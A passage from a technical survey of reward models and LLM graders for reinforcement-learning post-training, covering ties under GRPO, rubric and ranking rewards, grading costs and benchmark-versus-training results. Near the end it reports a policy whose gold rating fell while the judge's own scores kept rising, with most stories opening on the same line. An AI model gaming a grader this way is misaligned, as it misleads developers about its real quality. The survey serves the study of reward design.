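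GRPO gets no training signal from a group of outputs with equal rewards. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a program's test result with a grader's score, and the grader's score is constant, only the test result can rank the outputs. A reward model can avoid tied scores if its training examples include close alternatives for the same problem, such as a sound line of reasoning and damaged copies of it.

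Developers can also get finer scores from a grader without changing its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, averaged the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 7, the reward is 7.6.

A scalar reward model gives the same output the same score every time. A general-purpose grader's verdict can vary because it chooses its tokens partly at random, to a degree that developers control with a setting called temperature. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70 per cent of the time at 1.

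Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position biases of the 21 graders, yet both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability.

### Generative reward models

To train a generative reward model, developers usually give a language model two answers and have it write a critique and choose the better one. They then reward the model if its choice matches the human label. The trained model can be more accurate than one that is only prompted, and people can read its critiques.

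But the critique may not be the reason for the choice, or even correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. They compared models' critiques with critiques written by people. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26.1 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. In one example, a judge correctly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution and praises its structure. But it calls both accounts accurate, although the rejected one contains historical errors.

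Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a person's. This produced more accurate verdicts than rewarding the choice alone. Human critiques are scarce, so the researchers also trained another model to predict the extra reward for examples without a human critique.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained to write its own criteria. It reads a prompt and any number of answers, writes principles suited to that prompt, critiques each answer against them and scores each from 1 to 10. An early experiment showed why the principles needed training. On a set of hard chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge stayed at about 76 per cent when it used principles it had written itself. Keeping only principles that had led to correct scores raised its accuracy to 77.8 per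 cent, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 59.1 to 68.0 per cent.

DeepSeek-GRM's training had two stages. The researchers first had existing models write judgments of answers with known labels. They discarded the wrong judgments, dropped examples that the models always got right, and trained DeepSeek-GRM to imitate the rest. For some examples they showed the models the best answer in advance, but the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts. In the second stage, they trained DeepSeek-GRM with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

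DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times. Each judgment may produce different principles, and adding up 32 scores from 1 to 10 gives a much finer scale than a single score. Sampling doesn't help a scalar reward model, which would return the same number 32 times. The researchers trained a scalar model, called a meta reward model, to recognise sound judgments, and used it to keep the best 16 of the 32 judgments.

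The table compares scorers on tasks with checkable answers (PPE Correctness) and on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness (RMB). The overall score averages these two results with those from two other tests. All the scorers except GPT-4o use the same 27-billion-parameter base model.

| Scorer | Checkable tasks | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Bradley-Terry) | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
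| Scalar model that compares pairs | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| "LLM-as-a-judge" baseline | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The overall scores are close, but the strengths differ. The scalar models did best on checkable tasks and worst on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained the "LLM-as-a-judge" baseline on compatible data, so it isn't an untrained grader. GPT-4o is a fairer example of prompting alone, and it beat DeepSeek-GRM until the researchers combined several of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments and filtered out the weaker ones. Eight judgments were enough to put DeepSeek-GRM ahead, with an overall score of 72.0.

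### Training and prompting on the same task

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu et al., 2026) compared a trained reward model with an off-the-shelf grader on websites built by AI models. Users of Arena, a platform for comparing models, had asked two models for a website without knowing which models they were, then voted for the better site. The test used 6,858 of these votes from July 2026. An AI agent tried out each site with up to 30 actions, such as clicks and key presses, and the scorers received a recording of the session along with the site's code.

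The off-the-shelf grader, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted 69.1 per cent of the votes. The reward model was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 20,160 earlier human votes of the same kind. The paper gives its accuracy as 70.2 per cent in one place and 70.8 in another, possibly because the researchers varied how much code the model received. Training on those votes therefore gave the reward model a lead of only one or two points. Giving the grader recordings as well as code made a bigger difference, raising its accuracy from 65.6 to 69.1 per cent.

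The comparison did not use the strongest model of either kind. The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash partly for its low cost. The reward model had 9 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter one did about a point better in a separate test on games. The reward model also had to judge newer and more advanced sites than those it was trained on, as it would in practice.

Whether a trained reward model or a prompted general-purpose model grades better depends on the question. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter reward model with the combined verdicts of the prompted models that helped label its training data. The reward model averaged 88.6 across seven tests, and the prompted models averaged 86.0. The prompted models scored higher on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, which test correctness, while the reward model scored higher on most of the other tests,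 which depend more on taste.

This is the opposite of DeepSeek's result, in which scalar models did best on checkable tasks. The results probably differ because the Skywork group included stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3. Results for prompted graders go out of date quickly as general-purpose models improve, so a trained scorer that beats GPT-4o may lose to a grader from 2026.

### What a judgment costs

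A scalar reward model reads the prompt and output in one pass through the network and returns a score. A grader reads them the same way but then needs another pass for every token it writes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *CAMEL* that one 32-billion-parameter generative reward model wrote an average of about 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

Reasoning before scoring can take as much computing during training as the policy does. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to reason before scoring and allowed them up to 4,096 tokens per judgment, twice the policies' limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. They used four nodes of eight GPUs to train the policy and another four to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so judging took up to about 3,840 GPU-hours.

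Chi and colleagues used 24 nodes of the same size for their policy and only one more to run both the scalar reward model and the browser that tested the websites. Their policy wrote much longer outputs, so the contrast doesn't come entirely from the scorer.

Developers who use a grader through an outside service pay for each judgment. In *Judging the Judges*, a judgment with the combined prompt in both orders cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, 100 million judgments, roughly one for each attempt in Beam's training run, would cost about $100,000 with Gemini and $1.5 million with Claude. Gemini also agreed with people slightly more often, 71.0 per cent of the time compared with 69.5 per cent for Claude.

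Some systems save money by reasoning only about difficult cases. CAMEL, a 14-billion-parameter generative reward model, first gives its verdict as a single token. If it assigns one verdict at least 148 times the probability of the other, it stops. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. To keep it from just repeating the first, Zhu and colleagues trained it on each pair of answers twice, once with each possible first verdict already filled in. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8 per cent with no reflection, 81.1 with reflection on uncertain cases and 82.9 with reflection on all cases.

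Xu and colleagues use a fast reward model alongside a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model compares two answers, estimates how unfamiliar the pair is, and passes unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1. They chose a model that compares pairs because Bradley-Terry scores can shift by any amount from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to define how uncertain a single score is. They also tried to separate unfamiliar pairs from pairs on which people disagree, since a stronger grader can't resolve differences in taste.

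On RM-Bench, the fast model alone judged all 11,943 pairs in 518 seconds with 68.0 per cent accuracy. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 88.1 per cent but took 5,642 seconds, much of it due to the service's limit of 200 requests a minute. Sending only the most unfamiliar 44 per cent of pairs gave 81.9 per cent accuracy in 3,007 seconds, compared with 77.1 per cent accuracy when the same number of pairs was chosen at random.

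The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. With the fast reward model alone, the policy won 28.1 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, up from 24.5 per cent before training. Sending 18 per cent of the training comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the win rate to 29.8 per cent, while sending a similar share chosen at random raised it to 28.5 per cent.

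## How does a grader's verdict become a reward?

A grader gives its verdict in words, such as "yes", "partly" or "answer B is better", and developers choose the rule that turns those words into a reward. That choice affects how much the policy can learn from the same grader.

### Adding up a rubric

In the simplest rubric reward, the grader decides whether an output meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance:

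reward = total weight of the criteria met / total positive weight

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an output meets the first and third. Its reward is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault and have a negative weight. If the same output had a fault with a weight of −4, its reward would fall to (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an output that meets every good criterion and has no faults gets a reward of 1.

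The division has no effect in the standard version of GRPO. All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt and share a rubric, so the division shrinks their rewards by the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels that out. If developers don't divide by the standard deviation, the original division stops prompts with heavier rubrics from moving the policy more.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric rewards on about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Language models wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential (a weight of 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). An output earned a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall.

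One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applied the formula, used all the patient's data and recommended the full 780 could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3, for a reward of 0.32. This is because a weighted sum only withholds credit for the dangerous dose, so the answer keeps the credit for its arithmetic.

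### What the rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 outputs per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader gave a verdict on each criterion and a formula added them up. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the output a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on ratings given without a rubric.

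The single rating based on the whole rubric worked best. Compared with ratings given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so the smaller gain there doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. Using the same generic rubric for every prompt worked less well because it missed what each question required.

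A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench and 1,000 for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the grader based its rating on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and output only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
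| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer, and combining the two helped most. The importance labels seem to have added little. In a related test, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent without the labels, stayed at 37.2 without the pitfalls, and fell to 34.9 with only the essential criteria.

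Code can check some requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, more reliably than a grader can. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines three scores. A grader marks each rubric criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and separately rates the whole output from 0 to 10. Programs check any fixed constraints. With equal weights, an output with a rubric score of 0.7, an overall rating of 8 and full marks from the programs gets (0.7 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.83.

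Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different parts of this reward. Before training, the policy averaged 40.3 across two instruction-following tests and one writing test. Training with the rubric alone raised the average to 47.2, adding the overall rating raised it to 47.8, and adding the programs raised it to 49.9. Training with a public reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family raised it to 44.2. That model led to slightly better writing scores than the rubric alone, but it made the policy slightly worse on one of the instruction-following tests.

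### Why ties matter

GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, and partial ties lose information too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight outputs, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 tie. GRPO gives each of the six top outputs an advantage of about 0.47, the 0.6 output −0.28 and the 0 output −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the two weaker outputs but not which of the six is best.

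Outputs with different strengths can get the same reward. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an output that meets only the first criterion gets 0.5, and so does one that meets only the second and third. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a reward that can break such ties, based on statistical models developed for scoring exams. It accounts for how sharply each criterion distinguishes good outputs from poor ones. If the three criteria had values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on that measure, the first output would total 1.0 and the second 1.4, so the second would get the higher reward.

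A finer scale also reduces ties. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives half credit for partly meeting a criterion. Scores on many checkable criteria still cluster in a narrow range, so the method spreads the scores out within each group before combining them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks outputs by strict rules first, then breaks ties by averaging 0-to-100 scores on broader principles.

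The grader in that work used more than 90 different scores, but a fine scale is not necessarily accurate. With one set of rubrics, 47 per cent of the scores for preferred answers were 80 or higher, as were 28 per cent of those for rejected answers. Such scores will break most ties, but they will sometimes favour the worse answer.

### Ways of asking for the verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested how the form of the verdict affects training. Their standard method gave the grader one criterion at a time and had it write a critique before answering true or false. They changed one part of this method at a time.

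The experiments used two small policies, with 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the medical and scientific prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The grader during training was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four test sets. Two policies, two graders and four test sets gave 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows in how many of these the changed method had a higher average score than the standard one.

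| Change to the standard method | All comparisons | With the 3B grader | With the 20B grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Verdict first, then critique | 12 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Verdict with no critique | 8 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All criteria in one request | 6 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, grader and subject. But they helped consistently only with the larger grader, perhaps because the smaller one couldn't use the extra levels reliably. Ratings did not have to be more accurate than true-or-false verdicts to reduce ties. The larger grader agreed less closely with three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it gave true-or-false verdicts. However, agreement was measured differently for ratings, which still get 90 per cent credit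 when they are off by one point.

Giving the verdict before the critique helped most with the smaller grader. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it. But this doesn't explain why the verdict-first method also beat having no critique in 12 of the 16 comparisons. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so that advantage must come from the different wording of the request or from chance.

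With 7.5 criteria per rubric, grading a group of eight outputs takes about 60 requests if the grader judges each criterion separately, but only eight if it judges all of an output's criteria together. The smaller grader did badly with the combined requests. On science prompts, the share of tied pairs rose from 32.5 to 57.0 per cent for one policy and from 26.3 to 63.6 per cent for the other. It also answered "true" more often, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger grader's judgments changed much less.

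Many of the differences in test scores are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With the smaller policy and grader, for example, ratings raised the average on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, from 0.371 to 0.400, but the standard deviation between runs with ratings was 0.071. The 10 wins in 16 are also weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least that often about 23 per cent of the time. The evidence for putting the verdict first is stronger with the smaller grader. In one comparison, the score rose from 0.302 to 0.346, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.002.

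The researchers repeated the tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a grader of the same size. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, as did putting the verdict before the critique. Judging the criteria together did better in two of four.

A grader's scores can also be used to improve answers without training the policy. Zhang and colleagues had a grader rate several answers from 0 to 100 and kept the best. Choosing from four answers raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised them by 17.2. A single revision based on the grader's feedback raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Scoring unfinished answers was less reliable. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.1 when it simply answered, but between 40.5 and 54.8 when a grader chose which partial answers to continue. In all these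 experiments, the grader had the same rubric as the final test, whereas a product would first have to produce a rubric for each user's question.

### Rewards from rankings

Generative reward models that choose between two answers are commonly used to score an output by comparing it with a reference answer. The reward is the probability the model gives to the word that names the output as the winner. This works badly if the model reasons first, because once it has written that answer A is more accurate and complete, it is nearly certain to write "A" next, so most rewards end up close to 0 or 1.

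*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts wins instead. The reward model compares the outputs in a group with one another, and each output's reward is proportional to the number it beats, so an output that beats five others gets five times the reward of one that beats a single other. Repeating each comparison several times and taking the majority verdict makes the count more reliable. If the verdicts still form a cycle, *RRC* sets aside those with the least support until a consistent ranking remains.

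RRC's second version needs fewer comparisons because it compares each output only with a few fixed answers, called anchors, from a reference policy. With four anchors, 16 outputs require 64 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. With the same 8-billion-parameter generative reward model, rewards based on probabilities gave a score of 35.8, counting wins within the group gave 38.7, and counting wins against anchors gave 39.4. Taking the majority of eight verdicts on each anchor comparison raised the score to 41.3. A scalar reward model trained on the same preference labels gave 33.2, so the generative model's advantage ranged from 2.6 to 8.1 points depending on how the researchers turned its verdicts into rewards.

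*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a cheaper method that reuses earlier answers. For each prompt, it stores a list of answers sorted from worst to best, with four at the start. A general-purpose grader places each new output in one of the five slots below, between or above the stored answers. If several outputs fall in the same slot, the grader ranks only those. The complete ranking gives evenly spaced rewards:

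reward = −1 + 2 × (number of outputs ranked below) / (group size − 1)

In a group of eight, the worst output gets −1, the best gets 1, and one that ranks above four others gets about 0.14. The list of stored answers also changes as the policy improves. New outputs that fall outside its range can extend it at either end, and others fill crowded gaps between stored answers. The method removes stored answers that no longer help to separate new outputs.

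The experiments used Qwen3-8B as the policy and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. The table gives the average score on four tests of open-ended answers and the number of tokens the grader read and wrote during training.

| How the policy got its rewards | Average score | Grader tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 10, standard GRPO | 53.06 | 25 million |
| Separate scores from 0 to 10, best GRPO variant | 53.44 | 24 million |
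| RankBuffer without ranking inside the slots | 54.34 | 74 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.27 | 89 million |
| RRC, wins within the group | 57.71 | 201 million |

RankBuffer scored 3.83 points higher than the best method with separate scores. It nearly matched RRC with less than half the tokens, but still used over three times as many as standard GRPO. Its score fell by nearly three points when outputs in the same slot were left tied, which is direct evidence that ties hurt training. But the model that graded outputs during training also graded all four tests, so some of the gain may reflect the policy learning what that model scores highly.

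RRC's anchor version scored 51.61 in these experiments, below standard GRPO, although Wang and colleagues had found that it worked well. The anchors here were seven fixed answers from a public dataset, not answers from a reference policy. Once a policy can beat all seven, its outputs all get the same reward again. RankBuffer's results partly support this explanation. Its score fell to 55.01 when the stored answers stayed fixed after the first pass through the prompts. But in a version that started with the policy's own answers, keeping them fixed raised the score from 55.34 to 56.54.

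A complete ranking always separates the outputs, even when they are equally good, and it gives the same rewards whether the best output is far ahead or barely ahead. Separate scores can show that the outputs in a group are so similar in quality that there is little to learn from comparing them.

### Training a grader to score one output

Developers can avoid the extra work of comparing outputs by training a grader to score each one separately and consistently. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model trained to do this. The model first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then uses the same criteria to score every output from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. A grader that reads each output before writing its criteria may judge different outputs by different standards, which makes their scores harder to compare.

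The researchers first tested this idea by prompting a larger model, Qwen3-Max. Sharing one set of criteria across answers, instead of writing new criteria for each, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, 1.0 point on one with four, and 1.5 points on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that shared criteria help more when there are more answers to compare, as in a GRPO group.

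CE-RM learned to give scores without human scores to copy. It first imitated Qwen3-Max, then trained on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each prompt, it wrote four sets of criteria and used each set to score both answers twice. Suppose one set led to scores of 8 and 7 for the preferred answer and 7 and 5 for the rejected one. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so that set of criteria gets a reward of 0.75. The judgment that gave the preferred answer 8 gets a reward of 1, because it beats both of the rejected answer's scores, and the one that gave it 7 gets 0.5. A tie adds nothing to the reward, so the training also encourages the model to give the two answers different scores.

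Hu and colleagues then used different graders to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard and on two parts of its second version.

| Grader used in training | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
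| Similar to CE-RM, but with new criteria for each output | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

CE-RM beat CompassJudger1, which has eight times as many parameters but dates from 2024 and had done poorly on tests of judging. The version that wrote new criteria for each output is a fairer comparison, since its size and training were similar. CE-RM beat it by 4.7 to 9.2 points, more than the margins of error of about 1 to 2.5 points.

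Half-point steps allow only 21 scores, so outputs can still tie. Averaging four judgments of each output raises the number of possible scores to 81 and reduces random error. With groups of four outputs, this raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 75.7 to 78.3 and its creative writing score from 42.9 to 48.0, but the grader had to judge every output four times.

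## Does a scorer that does well on benchmarks train a better model?

Training a policy to test a scorer is expensive, so developers usually compare scorers on a benchmark first. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more outputs and a label that identifies the best one. The scorer's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it ranks that output first. Because the benchmark doesn't involve training a policy, developers have to assume that a scorer that ranks other models' outputs well will also train a good policy. Experiments since 2024 have often contradicted this assumption.

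### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, along with a public leaderboard. Its 2,985 prompts covered chat, reasoning and safety, and each came with one chosen and one rejected output. Some pairs compared correct code with buggy code, and others tested whether a scorer rated a refusal higher only when the model should refuse. By late 2024, NVIDIA's reward models were scoring about 93 per cent, which left little room to tell the best ones apart.

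High benchmark scores had also stopped predicting which reward models would train better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models of similar accuracy. According to a later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the policies trained against them performed very differently.

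*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real, previously unpublished conversations with chatbots, so developers could not have trained on them. In five of the six domains, the scorer must pick the one good output from four, so guessing gets 25 per cent instead of 50. The table compares a trained reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, with a general-purpose grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

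| Domain | Prompts | What the scorer has to recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Safety | 450 | A proper decision to help or refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
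| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average of the domains | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer should rate every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores. Malik and colleagues therefore also check whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct colours score between 2.0 and 2.4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the gap of 1.0 exceeds the spread of 0.4.

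### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling. One 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 outputs for each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the outputs they selected was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Scores in the benchmark's maths domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

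The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after its imitation stage, with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

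Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. Malik and colleagues traced this to the reward models' lineage, meaning the models they were built from. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly for the Tülu policy, even though Meta's Instruct model and Tülu were both trained from the same base model. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also hurt. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap caused by lineage. Another benchmark wouldn't have helped much either, because the 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and four other tests had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98.

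Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Several of the reward models that worked well in PPO had trained for more than one pass, which casts doubt on the custom of stopping after one. A reward model that doesn't match the developer's base model can still help, as Rufus-Air improved with a borrowed one.

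### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared accuracy with training value in creative writing, where no program can check the output. They used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, with the higher-voted story labelled as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to act as the gold evaluator, whose judgements they treated as correct in the rest of the experiment. It picked the higher-voted story in 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs.

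The gold evaluator then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained as judges on its labels. There were five sizes of judge, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, each with two versions. The answer-only version was trained by imitation to name the better story immediately. The thinking version reasoned in writing first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded verdicts that matched the gold label. On the held-out pairs, the thinking judges were more accurate at every size. The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge rose from 60.0 per cent before training to 83.2 per cent after it.

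Raychev and colleagues next used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the pair was left out of training. Every 10 steps, the researchers collected sample stories from the policy. The gold evaluator compared these snapshots, and they used its verdicts to give each one an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

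The table shows how far the best snapshot from the answer-only judge's run was ahead of the best from the thinking judge's.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
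| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judges produced better policies in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. They won the same seven settings when each run was scored by the average of its five best snapshots instead of by its single best. Five of the eight intervals for the lead lie wholly above zero, but the intervals account only for chance variation in the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so a repeat might come out differently.

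Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points during its training and trained a policy with each copy. The copy from step 250 produced a better policy than the copy from step 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2 per cent against 82.3 per cent).

Size was a more reliable predictor. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy was the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, so it can help to make a judge larger than the policy it trains. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

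### Trained judges against off-the-shelf ones

Raychev and colleagues also used the off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with only a prompt, as a general-purpose grader. Training the judge clearly helped in the answer-only version, where the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. The rating was higher with the trained judge throughout.

With thinking judges, the trained judge's policy reached a higher peak gold rating than the off-the-shelf judge's, 803 against 542. It peaked at step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. That late reversal is weak evidence, because ten steps earlier the trained judge's policy was ahead by 577 to 414, but its decline from the peak is harder to dismiss. While its gold rating fell by about 300 points, the rating computed from the trained judge's own verdicts rose from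 1,808 to 1,972, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would have thought the policy was still improving.

Raychev and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem, because the two versions of the judge also differed in their training method. Indeed, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better in training. The gold evaluator is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it and the answer-only judges may share preferences unrelated to good writing.

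A follow-up with a different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, was inconclusive. It compared the best snapshots on 40 prompts in each of two settings, and the answer-only policies won 42 of the 80 comparisons. They won 17 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. The winning stories also had an obvious fault. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories from the answer-only policy's best snapshot began with the same line.

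The experiment is therefore poor evidence about which stories people would prefer. It is better evidence about whether a judge that does well on a benchmark trains a better policy, because the same gold evaluator supplied the labels for the accuracy test and the ratings for the policies. The thinking judges matched its labels more often on a fixed set of stories, but the policies trained with them usually wrote stories that it rated lower.

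### A leading reward model that made worse labels

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal when choosing a scorer to rate 30 language models' answers to the same prompts and label preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 was at the top of RewardBench 2, where they measured its accuracy at 83.9 per cent. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, a general-purpose grader, got 74.4 per cent. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels performed significantly worse, so the researchers chose Qwen3. They don't report how much worse the policies were or explain why.

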